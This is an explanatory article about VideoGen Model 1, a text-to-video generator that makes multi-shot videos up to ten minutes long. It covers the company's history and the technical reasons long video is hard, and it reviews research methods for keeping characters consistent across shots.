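# VideoGen Model 1, a generator of multi-shot videos up to ten minutes long

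## What VideoGen released, and the company behind it

VideoGen Model 1 is an AI model that generates video from a written description. VideoGen, a San Francisco company that sells browser-based video-making software, released it in October 2026. The user types a prompt, optionally adds pictures, and gets back a finished video with sound, up to ten minutes long. Before then, VideoGen's customers could only request generated clips of up to 30 seconds.

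Model 1 makes multi-shot video, which consists of several shots with cuts between them. A shot is a stretch of video with no cut in it. Adverts, films and explainers are made of shots, and few ten-minute videos are a single shot. The people, places and style should stay the same from one shot to the next. A video model has to generate a person's likeness again in every shot, whereas a film crew can film the same actor each time.

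### What VideoGen has published about Model 1

VideoGen announced the model in its public changelog, in an undated entry between versions 4.4 and 4.5 of its software. The company writes that Model 1 "plans the story, dialogue, shots, and pacing, then generates and assembles the ...". It suggests using the model for product ads, short films, animations and explainers. It does not explain whether a single network does all of this or separate programs share the work.

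Users can add reference images, which show how a person, object or place should look. VideoGen accepts images of people, products, places and styles, all optional, and a reference image does not have to be the opening frame of the video. VideoGen's older tool for short clips, by contrast, first generates an opening frame and then animates it, according to *Prompt to video clip*, a VideoGen page for developers. An opening frame determines only what the viewer sees at the start, so a picture of a shopkeeper who first appears in the fourth minute is no use as an opening frame, but it can still serve as a reference. Model 1 also shares its references across scenes, which VideoGen says helps keep characters, locations and visual style consistent.

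VideoGen began with a limited partner release of Model 1. To join, a team opens Model 1 in the VideoGen app and requests access. An approved team receives an hourly generation limit and an allowance of video minutes, and can request more minutes from the same page. This allowance is separate from the credits that come with a normal subscription, which are the prepaid units VideoGen uses to charge for generation. Creators, filmmakers and studios, including students and amateurs, can also apply for a share of $1 million in free credits.

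The changelog entry for version 4.5 lists new access through VideoGen's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to VideoGen, and improvements to Model 1's handling of references, continuity between scenes, dialogue and music. In mid-November 2026, VideoGen's *Introduction* to the API described five ways of making a video and limited generated clips to 30 seconds, but did not mention Model 1. The API release notes published by 1 December covered the video-restyling feature from the same 4.5 update but did not mention Model 1 either, so neither page explained how to request a ten-minute video.

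The table below sets out what the changelog gives for Model 1 and where it gives nothing.

| Property | In VideoGen's changelog |
|---|---|
| Longest video | Ten minutes |
| Input | A text prompt, with optional reference images |
| Number of reference images | No figure |
| Sound | Yes, including dialogue and music |
| Resolution | No figure |
| Frame rate | No figure |
| Time to generate a video | No figure |
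| Editing controls specific to Model 1 | No description |
| Content screening | Covers both the user's input and the generated video |
| Marking | An invisible watermark that identifies the video as AI-generated |
| Design, size and training data | No description |

The completed entries rely solely on information from VideoGen. Ten minutes is an upper limit, and the company doesn't give a typical length or say how often long requests succeed. The missing resolution and frame rate make that limit harder to judge, since a low-resolution video with few frames per second takes far less computing than a high-resolution video with a high frame rate.

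VideoGen gives more detail about models it did not make. Its *Wan AI (Wan 2.7)* page, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a maximum length of 15 seconds, a maximum resolution of 1080p, three aspect ratios, the licence and a score from a public ranking. VideoGen's *Seedance 2.5 AI Video Generator*, on a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, lists the permitted references as 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips.

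VideoGen describes some general features that it does not attribute to Model 1, so they cannot be used to fill the gaps in the table. Version 4.5 lets customers restyle up to two minutes of existing footage and retry a failed scene in a storyboard while keeping the finished ones. VideoGen also tells API users that a video takes between a few seconds and several minutes to produce.

### From stock footage to a model of its own

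Anton Koenig and David Grossman founded VideoGen. Startup Explore, a podcast that interviewed Koenig, introduces him as chief executive, and Product Hunt's *VideoGen* lists Grossman as chief technology officer. The two met at a tennis academy in middle school and started the company in their college dorm rooms. They then joined the summer 2024 batch of Y Combinator, which invests in very young start-ups. In their launch post, Y Combinator's *VideoGen*, they reported more than a million users in under a year and named teams at Google and ByteDance among their customers.

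The product in that post took facts a customer supplied about a company or brand, wrote a script, read it out in a synthetic voice, cut together copyright-free footage to match the words and added captions. It did not generate any footage itself. The founders sold it as a way to save time. Writing, recording, licensing footage and editing each take hours, and a customer could now do them all in a few clicks and correct the result in a simple editor.

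Version 3.0 of the software kept and expanded this approach. An AI agent divided the customer's brief into sections, which the customer could revise before the agent added a voice-over and pictures to each. VideoGen also added more than 12 million items to the agent's stock library, including some from Wikimedia Commons, the media archive connected with Wikipedia. Stock footage suits a narrated explainer on a topic such as mortgages, where each picture only has to fit the sentence. It works poorly for a story, because a library rarely has footage of the same person in the same place doing what the script calls for next.

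VideoGen added generated video gradually. Version 3.2.0 offered a tool that made a five- to ten-second clip from a prompt, where a clip is the video a model returns for one request. A later update let customers animate a still image, and VideoGen said it would pick the best model for the job. This made the company a router, a service that passes a user's request to one of several models built by other companies. In April 2026 it opened the same service to outside developers with the first public release of its API, according to VideoGen's *v0.0.6*.

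By August 2026, VideoGen's *AI models* listed 16 video models for its router, all from other companies. They included Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan. Google and ByteDance, whose staff had been early customers, now supplied VideoGen as well.

VideoGen chooses which model handles a request based on its own internal tests, compliance requirements and what the user seems to want. Customers choose a quality tier (Low, Standard, High or Max) and have less say over the model than the marketing suggests. On its page for Seedance 2.5, VideoGen invites people to use that model "directly", but the instructions have them pick a tier or type a prompt. The page's sample request for developers includes a prompt and a video length but no field for the model's name, and the page for Wan 2.7 has the identical request. VideoGen's *Generate video clip*, the reference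 page for that request, states that developers do not pick a model.

As part of its compliance routing, VideoGen promises never to send sensitive data to models hosted by "foreign adversaries such as China". Under that promise, it can still use Chinese models hosted elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, published the weights of Wan 2.7 (the numbers that make up the trained network) under a licence that lets anyone run the model on their own machines, so a request to Wan need not leave the United States. VideoGen does not explain on the same page how it decides which data is sensitive.

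A router gains new models as soon as its suppliers release them and doesn't pay to train them, but each clip can only be as long as those models allow. Version 4.0 of VideoGen worked around this limit with a workflow called storyboard to video. The customer plans a series of scenes, the software generates each one, and the scenes go into the editor together. At first, VideoGen used character grids and generated the scenes in sequence to help recurring characters look consistent. The early storyboard relied on still images, but version 4.1 generated the scenes as video from end to end. Version 4.2 let several characters speak with matching lip movements and made the storyboard the default for most new videos. Version 4.4 let customers save locations and props for reuse in later scenes, as they already could with characters and products, and allowed scenes of up to 30 seconds.

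VideoGen was already selling multi-shot video when it announced Model 1. The new model requires less work from customers, who give it one prompt instead of a storyboard and leave the planning to the model. VideoGen is also now responsible for a model of its own, though it still runs its router. In November 2026, the API continued to send ordinary clip requests to whichever model VideoGen judged suitable. The company says it has an audience of more than five million creators and teams, but only those with approved access could use Model 1 at that time.

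### How a video model makes a clip

A clip can hold one shot or several. ByteDance Seed's *Tech Report of Seedance 1.0 Is Now Publicly Available* (2025), which introduces an ancestor of Seedance 2.5, describes a ten-second video with two or three changes of shot, and therefore three or four shots, moving between wide, medium and close-up views. The technical report itself, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), describes multi-shot generation as native to the model's design, meaning that the model generates the cuts along with the pictures and no editor has to add them.

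VideoGen has not disclosed how Model 1 is built. Most recent video models are diffusion transformers, which use a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, to turn random noise into video over many small steps. The process has four parts: compression, noise, stepwise noise removal, and decoding.

Compression comes first because raw video contains so much data. One second at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second has about 22 million pixels, each with three numbers for its colour, or 66 million numbers in total. Most of them are nearly redundant. A patch of blue sky looks much like the patch beside it, and both change little by the next frame. Developers therefore train two networks together, an encoder that compresses the video into a much smaller block of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the frames from it. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt video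 looks as close as possible to the original.

The transformer works only on the compressed block, which the software cuts into small patches called tokens. In a common arrangement, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, which might show the corner of a window for a sixth of a second.

To train the transformer, developers spoil videos with noise and have the network work out how to repair them. Let *x* be a compressed video from the training set and *ε* a block of random numbers of the same size. The software picks a noise level *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

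z = (1 − t)x + tε

At *t* = 0 the mixture *z* is the clean video, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives *z*, the value of *t* and a caption. In one common version of the method, it must predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from the video to the noise. The training procedure measures the error and adjusts the network slightly, then repeats this over a vast number of videos, captions and noise levels.

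Generation runs the other way. There is no video to begin with, so the software starts at *t* = 1 with a block of random numbers. It feeds this block to the network together with the user's prompt, which a separate text network has already turned into numbers. The network returns a predicted direction *v*, and the software moves a short distance *Δ* against it:

new z = z − Δv

The result is slightly less noisy. The software feeds it back in, and after dozens of rounds *t* reaches 0, leaving a clean compressed video that wasn't in any training set. The early rounds settle the broad layout, such as where the figures stand and how the camera moves, and the late ones fill in texture. Different starting noise gives a different video for the same prompt, so users of these services often generate a clip several times and keep the best.

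The prompt influences every round. Many models strengthen this influence by computing the direction twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerating the difference. The video stops matching the description if the exaggeration is too weak, and colours and movement start to look unnatural if it is too strong.

Finally, the decoder turns the clean block into frames. *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the same process in HunyuanVideo, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. In that model, the transformer takes in noise, text and the current step and produces a noise-free block, which the decoder turns into video.

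What holds the picture together during all this is attention, the operation by which each token draws information from other tokens. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, and the closer the match, the more of the matching token's value it passes on. In the standard notation:

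attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *d* is the length of a single key, and the softmax function converts the match scores into shares that add up to one. Suppose a woman wears a red coat in the first shot and returns in the third. The coat's tokens in the third shot can match those in the first and copy the colour and the cut of the collar. Reference images can be used in the same way, as extra tokens that the video tokens draw on.

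This works most directly when the model makes the clip in a single pass, without extending or joining pieces. The model then removes the noise from all the tokens together, so the beginning and end of the clip can influence each other. When a model extends a clip instead, it continues from a finished one in a new pass, and the earlier part can no longer change. TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5 video generation model* (2026) reports that Seedance 2.5 generates 30 seconds in a single pass and can extend the result over several turns. Ten minutes would take twenty passes of that length. VideoGen has not disclosed how many seconds of video Model 1 generates in a single pass.

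## Why ten minutes is hard for a video model

Three leading video models of late 2026 can each generate at most 30 seconds of video in a single pass. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 reached that length in July, up from 15 seconds, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Alibaba released Wan3.0 in August, also doubling its predecessor's 15 seconds, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026). The Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2 in November. It generates 4 to 30 seconds, as one continuous shot or several, according to 杨 (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*.

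The limit on video length has risen quickly. In July 2025, *A Survey on Long-Video Storytelling Generation* (Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues) put it at 5 to 16 seconds for the best methods. Ten minutes is still far more than any of these three models can generate in a single pass. The most basic obstacle is the amount of computing required, and MAGI-2 shows how far developers go to reduce it.

### How MAGI-2 saves computing

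MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, but uses only about 28 billion of them on any one token. Sand.ai's *MAGI-2* (2026) describes the design as a mixture of experts, in which a selector picks a few small sub-networks, called experts, for each token and leaves the rest idle. The network can therefore store far more than a 28-billion-parameter one while doing about as much arithmetic per token.

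No single processor can hold all the experts, so developers spread them over many. Usually, a selector chooses experts for each token, and the software then sends the token to the processors that hold them. Choosing more experts increases traffic, and an expert that is chosen often overloads its processor while other processors wait. Sand.ai's software instead cuts each token into slices, each with its own selector and set of experts, and sends the slices to processors in a fixed pattern before the selectors choose. Traffic therefore stays the same however many experts they choose.

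Sand.ai had tried the design in August in a preview model with 114 billion parameters. That model split each token, a list of 3,072 numbers, into 12 slices of 256, according to 鹭羽 (2026), in *114B参数、6B激活，Sand.ai刚刚把全球首个千亿MoE视频生成模型开源了*. Each slice went to 6 experts, so 72 of the 3,072 experts in a layer processed each token. 杨 reports that at the full 480 billion parameters, the sliced design trained about 22% faster than another mixture-of-experts design given the same amount of computing.

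MAGI-2 also reduces computation by generating video at a lower resolution, then upscaling it to 1080p. According to *MAGI-2 Preview*, Sand.ai's code page for the preview version, the main model worked at 512 by 896 pixels and a second model enlarged the result to 1,088 by 1,920, so the main model handled less than a quarter as many pixels as the final video contained. Even so, the preview needed eight data-centre processors and could only make clips of exactly ten seconds.

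Choosing experts reduces the work the network does on each token separately, but attention still has to compare just as many tokens with each other, and that work grows fastest as a video gets longer.

### Counting tokens and pairs

The compression factors in *Wan* (2025), a technical report by Alibaba's Wan Team on an earlier model in the Wan series, can illustrate the problem, but they are not Model 1's. Wan's encoder shrinks a video fourfold in time and eightfold in both height and width. The transformer then takes each compressed frame in patches of 2 by 2, which gives the usual tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. For video at 1,280 by 720 pixels, each compressed frame contains:

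(1,280 / 16) × (720 / 16) = 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens

At 24 frames a second, fourfold compression leaves six compressed frames for every second of video, so ten seconds becomes 60 compressed frames and ten minutes becomes 3,600. Wan's encoder also keeps the first frame separate, so an 81-frame clip becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 compressed frames, according to *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026). The extra frame makes almost no difference to the total for a long video.

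Wan uses full attention, in which every token draws on every other token in the clip. The number of pairs is the square of the number of tokens:

| Length of video | Tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 216,000 | 47 billion |
| 30 seconds | 648,000 | 420 billion |
| 10 minutes | 12,960,000 | 168 trillion |

A ten-minute video is sixty times as long as a ten-second one, so a model that compares every part of the video with every other part has 60², or 3,600, times as many pairs to compare. It repeats these comparisons in every layer of the network and at every step of noise removal. The Wan Team gives about 50 steps as typical. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, which makes about 100 runs for one video.

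Attention is only part of the cost. For a single video, the *Wan* report's formula for the transformer's computing comes down to:

cost = L(αsh² + βs²h)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *s* the number of tokens, *h* the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and *α* and *β* are constants. The first term covers the work on each token separately, which grows 60-fold between ten seconds and ten minutes. The second covers attention, which grows 3,600-fold and so takes up a growing share of the computing. At one million tokens, attention can account for 95% of Wan's training time. A rough extrapolation from that figure suggests that ten minutes takes about 2,900 times as much computing as ten seconds. The Wan Team made generation 1.62 times faster by reusing results from earlier steps, which helps with a short clip but offsets very little of that increase.

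Memory use grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of tokens, but it starts high. Training Wan's 14-billion-parameter model on a single video of one million tokens can take more than 8 terabytes for intermediate results alone, as much as a hundred 80-gigabyte processors hold. Thirteen million tokens would take more than 100 terabytes. Generating a video takes much less memory than training on one, because the software can discard most intermediate results as it goes. But to generate ten minutes in a single pass, a developer would normally have to train the model on videos of about that length.

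Wan's encoder and decoder can handle a video of any length because they process at most four frames at a time and carry a little information forward from the previous group. The transformer cannot work this way as long as every token draws on every other.

### Drift

The obvious way to avoid the quadratic growth in token pairs is to generate a short clip and then continue from it. Twenty separate 30-second passes involve 8.4 trillion token pairs, a twentieth of the number for a single ten-minute pass, though the model also needs some computation to process the earlier footage. Seedance 2.5's extensions work this way. In one of ByteDance's examples, the user supplies a finished clip and asks for another 30 seconds in which a boy with a football runs off a subway train and a man chases him into the street. ByteDance Seed says that the main characters, settings and pacing stay consistent through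 repeated extensions, and that users can reach several minutes this way.

The method's weakness is that the model continues from its own output. In training, it usually learns to continue real footage, which has no generation errors. In use, it continues footage that contains small mistakes, such as skin that is slightly too smooth or a jacket with a button missing. The model cannot distinguish these mistakes from features of the scene, so the next piece is likely to repeat them and add new ones. As the mistakes build up, the footage looks less like the training footage, and the model's predictions get worse. This causes drift, the gradual change of faces, objects, colours or sound as a video gets longer. Elmoghany and colleagues describe this build-up in models that generate a video piece by piece, and in mid-2025 they put its start at about 16 seconds.

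A simple calculation shows why the number of extensions matters. Suppose each piece adds an error of size *δ* and also keeps a fraction *a* of the error it inherited. After twenty pieces the error is:

e = δ(1 + a + a² + … + a¹⁹)

If the model neither corrects nor worsens the error it inherits, *a* is 1 and the final error is 20 times that of a single piece. If it corrects a tenth of the inherited error each time, the final error is about 9 times as large, and if it worsens it by a tenth, about 57 times. Two models whose 30-second clips look equally good can therefore produce very different ten-minute videos, though no single number can measure the error in a real video.

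A model that generates a long video piece by piece loses information about the earlier pieces. If a woman leaves the story in the second minute and returns in the eighth, a model that draws only on the last 30 seconds has to invent her appearance again from the prompt. Storing more of the earlier video would help, but every stored frame adds tokens for attention to compare.

Cuts make consistency even harder. Within a shot, each frame closely resembles the one before it, so the model can predict most of the next frame from the last. After a cut to a new angle, nearly every pixel changes, and the model has to infer how the same face and room look from there. Elmoghany and colleagues list several related difficulties, including scenes with more than one character and characters whose size changes as they move relative to the camera.

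Drift is harder to notice in a video where very little happens. Some surveyed methods reached 150 seconds, but often with repetitive frames and little change over time. A nearly still landscape can run for minutes without an obvious error, so length alone is a poor guide to how well a model handles a story.

### Too few long videos to learn from

A model needs examples of what it should produce, so more computing alone would not be enough. An hour of footage yields 720 clips of five seconds but only six of ten minutes. According to Elmoghany and colleagues, open data sets typically have examples only a few seconds long and rarely label the type of shot, the camera movement, the characters' emotions or the background. Most also restrict commercial use.

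Developers commonly make the shortage worse by preparing footage with shot-detection software, which compares neighbouring frames and splits a video wherever the picture changes abruptly. Each piece shows one continuous action that a single caption can describe, which suits a model that makes short clips. But splitting also removes the cuts, which show how a director moves from a wide view to a close-up while keeping the same people in the same room.

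The software then filters the pieces. Alibaba's Wan Team kept only videos longer than four seconds and checked them for blur, overexposure, too much on-screen text and other faults. These first checks removed about half of the material. The team also excluded crowded street scenes and shaky camera work, and used fewer interviews because little moves in them. A ten-minute example is more likely to fail such tests than a short clip because it has to pass them from beginning to end. Interviews are among the easiest long videos to find, but a model learns little about action from them.

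Wan's training clips stayed at five seconds while the team raised the resolution in three stages to 720p. The *Wan* report gives two reasons for this kind of caution. At 720p, clips of 81 frames already slowed training so much that the model trained on too few examples in the time available. They also used so much memory that the team could process only a few at once, which made training unstable. Training on long clips therefore takes a lot of time and memory, even when a developer has the clips.

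Training videos also need captions. The text that accompanies videos on the web is usually too brief to teach a model much, so developers generate their own. For the *Goku* (2025) models, researchers used a language model to make captions richer and more accurate, which gave them about 36 million pairs of video and text. Alibaba's Wan Team built a captioning model that looks at three frames per second, up to 129 frames, which covers 43 seconds of video. Ten minutes at the same rate would take 1,800 frames. The team also found that the leading commercial models of the time were poor at identifying camera angles and movements, so it labelled a set of videos with this information.

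A caption for a long multi-shot video has to describe each shot and also make clear which people and places recur, such as a woman who appears in the third shot and again in the fortieth, or a room that is shown again at night. The caption also has to fit within the amount of text the model accepts. Wan's text sequence is 512 word-pieces long, which is ample for a five-second video but would leave only about five word-pieces per shot in a ten-minute video with a hundred shots. Newer models accept much more text. MAGI-2 takes prompts of up to 20,000 characters, but for at most 30 seconds of video.

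Sand.ai has also changed its training data. 杨 reports that in the main stage of MAGI-2's training, the company kept as much footage as possible with frequent cuts, several people interacting and complicated sound, so that the model could learn these from real examples. This helps with cuts within a 30-second clip, but it cannot teach the model how a story develops over ten minutes.

Developers cannot safely fill the gap with generated video either. The Wan Team found that generated images could noticeably worsen the model even when they made up less than 10% of the training data, so the team trained a classifier to remove them.

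## Generating many shots with one model

To make several minutes of video with one model, a developer has to cut the number of token pairs while still letting information pass between shots. Some researchers generate all the shots together and restrict which tokens can draw on which. Every shot can influence every other, but all the tokens have to fit in the computer's memory at once. Others generate the shots in order and give the model a small memory of the earlier ones. Video length then has no fixed limit, but errors can build up from shot to shot.

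### Widening attention from a shot to a scene

A model that generates one shot at a time will usually show a different woman and a different kitchen each time it is asked for "a woman in a kitchen". In *Long Context Tuning for Video Generation*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) continued training such a model, with 3 billion parameters, on whole scenes of up to nine shots. Their method adds no parameters. It puts the text and video tokens of all the shots into one sequence, and every token attends to all the others instead of only those in its own shot.

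Attention does not depend on the order of tokens, so developers give each token coordinates in time, height and width. If every shot started from the same coordinates, the network could not distinguish a token in the third shot from one in the first. Guo and colleagues therefore place the shots one after another along the coordinate range, with each shot's description just before it. Within a shot, the distances between text and video stay the same as in the original model, which preserves that model's ability to follow a description.

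They also change how training adds noise. An ordinary model has one noise level *t* for the whole clip. Here each shot *i* has its own:

zᵢ = (1 − tᵢ)xᵢ + tᵢεᵢ

A shot with *tᵢ* near 0 is almost clean, and the network learns to use it as a guide for the noisier shots. After training, the same model can generate all the shots together or continue the story from a finished shot.

The training data came from films, documentaries and other public video. Software found the scenes and then the shots inside them, and Google's Gemini 1.5 described the characters, setting and story of each scene as well as the events of each shot. This gave about 500,000 scenes with an average of five shots each. The team added about a million single shots, split where the action changed, so that the model also learned to continue without a cut. Training took 135,000 steps on 128 Nvidia H800 processors, with frames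 no larger in area than 480 by 480 pixels.

Guo and colleagues compared Long Context Tuning with three systems that first fix the characters' appearance in still images. No automatic measure of consistency across a scene existed, so they asked people to rank the videos and to give consistency between shots priority over visual quality. Long Context Tuning scored 3.79 and the next best system 2.50. Its videos also matched the text best, but its automatic score for image quality was the lowest of the four, at 67.4 against 74.0 for the highest. The longest example lasts three minutes and has about 20 shots, more than twice as many as the model handled at once in training.

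For longer stories, VideoGen Model 1 lets a person choose which earlier shots it draws on, because the most useful shot is often not the most recent.

### Giving each shot its own description

When every token draws on all the text, instructions can leak from one shot into another, so that a request for a close-up in the second shot also affects the first. Qi, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mask2DiT*, prevent this with a mask, a table that records for each pair of tokens whether one may draw on the other. The mask *M* enters the attention formula as an extra term:

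attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

*M* is 0 for a permitted pair and minus infinity for a forbidden one, which reduces the forbidden token's attention weight to zero. Each description then affects only its own shot. All the video tokens can still attend to one another, so a face or a room can look the same across shots.

The team adapted CogVideoX, an openly available model, to generate three shots together. In some training rounds, they left the first two shots clean, added noise only to the third, and measured the error only on that shot. The model can therefore add further shots one at a time. Sequences of related shots were scarce, so the team trained the model first on unrelated videos joined end to end, then on real sequences.

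On 50 test scenes of three shots each, Mask2DiT scored 71% for visual consistency, compared with 55% for the unmodified CogVideoX. StoryDiffusion, which draws a set of matching still pictures for another model to animate, scored 69% and followed the text slightly better. The two systems' averages across both measures were nearly equal, at 47.5% and 47.3%. Mask2DiT had a clearer advantage on a measure of how closely generated videos resemble real ones, with the best result of the five systems.

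*HoloCine* (2025) applies a similar restriction to longer videos. It builds on the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Wan2.2 and takes a general description of the scene plus one for each shot. Of this text, a shot's tokens draw only on the general description and the shot's own. The restriction matters most for the cuts. In a trial with a 5-billion-parameter model, the score for the number and timing of cuts was 0.97 with the restriction and 0.63 without it. The unrestricted model tended to stay in the opening scene and ignore a request for a close-up.

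### Thinning attention between shots

Masking the text saves little computing, because descriptions have few tokens. The large saving comes from limiting which video tokens draw on each other. Suppose a ten-minute video consists of 120 five-second shots. With Wan's compression at 720p, each shot has 108,000 tokens. If every token draws only on its own shot, the total is:

120 × 108,000² = 1.4 trillion pairs

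Full attention over a ten-minute video needs 168 trillion token pairs, 120 times as many as attention kept inside each shot. Dividing a video into *N* equal shots and keeping attention inside them reduces the number of pairs by a factor of *N*.

The shots then share only the text, and a phrase like "an old man in a grey coat" fits thousands of faces. HoloCine trained a version of its model with no connection between shots, and the old man in its example changed drastically from one shot to the next.

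Their solution is to summarise each shot by the tokens of its first frame. Every token draws on all of its own shot and on the summaries of all the shots. For *N* shots of *L* tokens each, with *S* tokens in a summary:

pairs = N(L² + L × N × S)

With 120 shots and 3,600 tokens in a frame, this gives 7 trillion pairs.

| Attention pattern | Token pairs for ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Every token draws on every other | 168 trillion |
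| Within each shot only | 1.4 trillion |
| Within each shot, plus one summary frame from every shot | 7.0 trillion |

The summaries restored almost all the lost consistency. In the 5-billion-parameter trial, similarity between shots of the same character was 0.723 with full attention, 0.723 with summaries and 0.676 with no connection between shots. The measure is insensitive, since a complete change of face lowered it by less than 0.05, so HoloCine's lead over StoryDiffusion in the main test, 0.751 to 0.736, is hard to interpret.

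A first frame cannot show a person who walks in later in the shot. But in each layer of the transformer, the first frame's tokens draw on the rest of their shot, so they can pick up some information about that person and make it available to other shots in the next layer.

*HoloCine* describes its computation as growing almost in proportion to the number of shots. This is reasonable for its training videos, which have at most 13 shots. With 13 five-second shots, the summaries add less than half as many pairs as the shots themselves. But the number of summary pairs grows with the square of *N*, and at 120 shots they account for four-fifths of the total. The model would also have to hold all 13 million tokens in memory at once. *UnityShots* (2026) and *Memento* (2026) both cite memory as a reason joint generation does not extend to long stories.

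HoloCine trains its model on 400,000 sequences from films and television, lasting about 5, 15 or 60 seconds, at 480 by 832 pixels. The longest are a tenth of VideoGen Model 1's ten-minute maximum. At these lengths, the model can preserve small details between shots. In one example, a blue magnet in the background of the first shot reappears in the same place in the fifth, after a different shot in between.

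The same tendency can spoil a story. In another example, the first shot shows an empty glass, the second shows someone pouring water into it, and the third shows the glass empty again. The model reproduced the glass's earlier appearance when the story required a change. A ten-minute story has many more such changes than a one-minute scene.

### Generating in order from stored frames

Sand.ai's MAGI-1, released in 2025 as a forerunner of MAGI-2, generates video in chunks of 24 frames. The tokens in a chunk attend only to that chunk and earlier ones. The model starts each chunk once the previous one is partly denoised, and it works on up to four at a time, each noisier than the one before. The video can be as long as the user wants.

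Recent chunks are a good guide to how a movement should continue, but after a cut they may not show the person who appears next.

*FilmWeaver*, an AAAI conference paper by Luo, Li and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, deals with this by keeping two stores of frames. The temporal cache holds recent frames of the current shot, with the older ones more heavily compressed. The shot cache holds key frames (selected stills) from earlier shots.

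At the start of a video both caches are empty and the model works from the text alone. To lengthen the opening shot, it draws on the temporal cache. At a cut, the software clears that cache, so the old movement does not carry over, and fills the shot cache with the key frames most relevant to the new description. To find them it uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert text and pictures into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that match. If *a* is the list for the description and *b* the list for a key frame, their similarity is:

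sim(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The software keeps the few frames with the highest values. If the new shot then needs to be longer, the model uses both caches.

The model learned to copy the stored frames, so its videos had less movement and followed the prompt less closely. To counter this, the team added noise to the stored frames during training and sometimes included irrelevant key frames, which forced the model to use the text to identify the useful ones. The team could add a lot of noise to the shot cache, but too much in the temporal cache made the motion incoherent.

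Removing FilmWeaver's shot cache lowered overall consistency from 75% to 65%. Removing the noise raised consistency slightly, to 76%, but lowered the match with the text from 31.2 to 28.1. Copying can therefore raise a model's consistency score. FilmWeaver led the nearest other system, VideoStudio, by only about one percentage point in character consistency. The longest story in the paper has eight shots, although the method sets no limit.

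### Faces and voices in JoyAI-Echo

JD, a Chinese online retailer, has released the code and weights of a model that generates much longer stories with sound. *JoyAI-Echo* (2026), from JD's research group Joy Future Academy, presents version 1.0 and reports that faces and voices stay consistent over five minutes. The model is based on LTX-2.3, from the company Lightricks. Anyone can download JD's model, but only for research and other non-commercial use.

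Version 1.0 makes shots of 241 frames at 25 frames per second, just under ten seconds each, according to its code page, JD's *JoyAI-Echo*. Each slot in the model's memory pairs a picture with a voice from the same earlier shot. According to SuanNi's *How JoyAI‑Echo Overcomes Forgetting in Minute‑Long Video Generation*, a secondary account, the model uses the first three slots to anchor the characters and the latest four for context.

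A memory of this size takes little compute. With Wan's compression factors (LTX-2.3 has its own), a ten-second shot has 216,000 tokens and seven stored frames add 25,200. Sixty such shots make ten minutes and involve about 3.5 trillion token pairs, half as many as HoloCine's pattern needs. Doubling the video's length only doubles the compute, because the memory stays the same size. The model never has to hold more than one shot and its memories at a time. JD reports that generating shots at 1,280 by 736 pixels uses at most 46 to 50 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre processor.

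Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds*, describe version 1.5, which JD released in August. The model generates shot *Sₜ* from its description *cₜ*, the memory *Mₜ₋₁* and, optionally, an opening image *Iₜ*. The software then updates the memory with the finished shot:

Sₜ ~ p(S | cₜ, Mₜ₋₁, Iₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

Here ~ means that the model draws the shot at random from the possibilities *p* allows, and *U* is the update.

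For each earlier shot it selects, the software stores one frame and all the speech, after filtering out music and background noise. Version 1.0 stored a short stretch of sound chosen for its loudness. That stretch could be mostly music, which the model then treated as part of a voice and reinforced in shot after shot.

The model distinguishes these memories from the shot it is generating by their time coordinates. The current shot occupies positions below 500, the memories are at 500, 550, 600 and so on, and any material the user supplied in advance starts at 5,000. A user can therefore provide a face and a voice before the first shot is generated.

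JoyAI-Echo recalls memories by character, whereas FilmWeaver compares whole frames with a description. A planner, a language model that writes the script and sends each shot to the video model, keeps separate entries for every character and looks up those who appear in the next shot. What else it supplies depends on the cut:

- If the story moves to a new place, the planner supplies the faces and voices but no earlier view of the setting.
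- If the camera angle changes within the same scene, it adds a frame that shows the layout and lighting.
- If one action continues across the cut, the new shot also starts from the last frame of the old one.

To teach the model to use such memories, the researchers collected clips of the same character from different scenes in films, television and web video. In each training example, the memories and the shot to be generated differ in clothing, background, lighting and dialogue, so copying a stored frame helps little and the model has to learn what stays the same about the person.

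Duan and colleagues tested the system on 100 stories with 3,000 shots in total. The table shows three of their measures, and higher scores are better on each.

| System | Visual similarity between shots | Character consistency | Voice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3, continuing from the last frame | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| LTX-2.5, continuing from the last frame | 0.778 | 0.664 | 0.760 |
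| JoyAI-Echo 1.0 | 0.803 | 0.779 | 0.813 |
| JoyAI-Echo 1.5 | 0.826 | 0.794 | 0.852 |

The comparison with LTX-2.3 is the most informative because both versions of JoyAI-Echo build on that model. Continuing from the last frame preserves a character much less well than a memory of several shots does, although JoyAI-Echo also had extra training, and version 1.5 had the planner's help.

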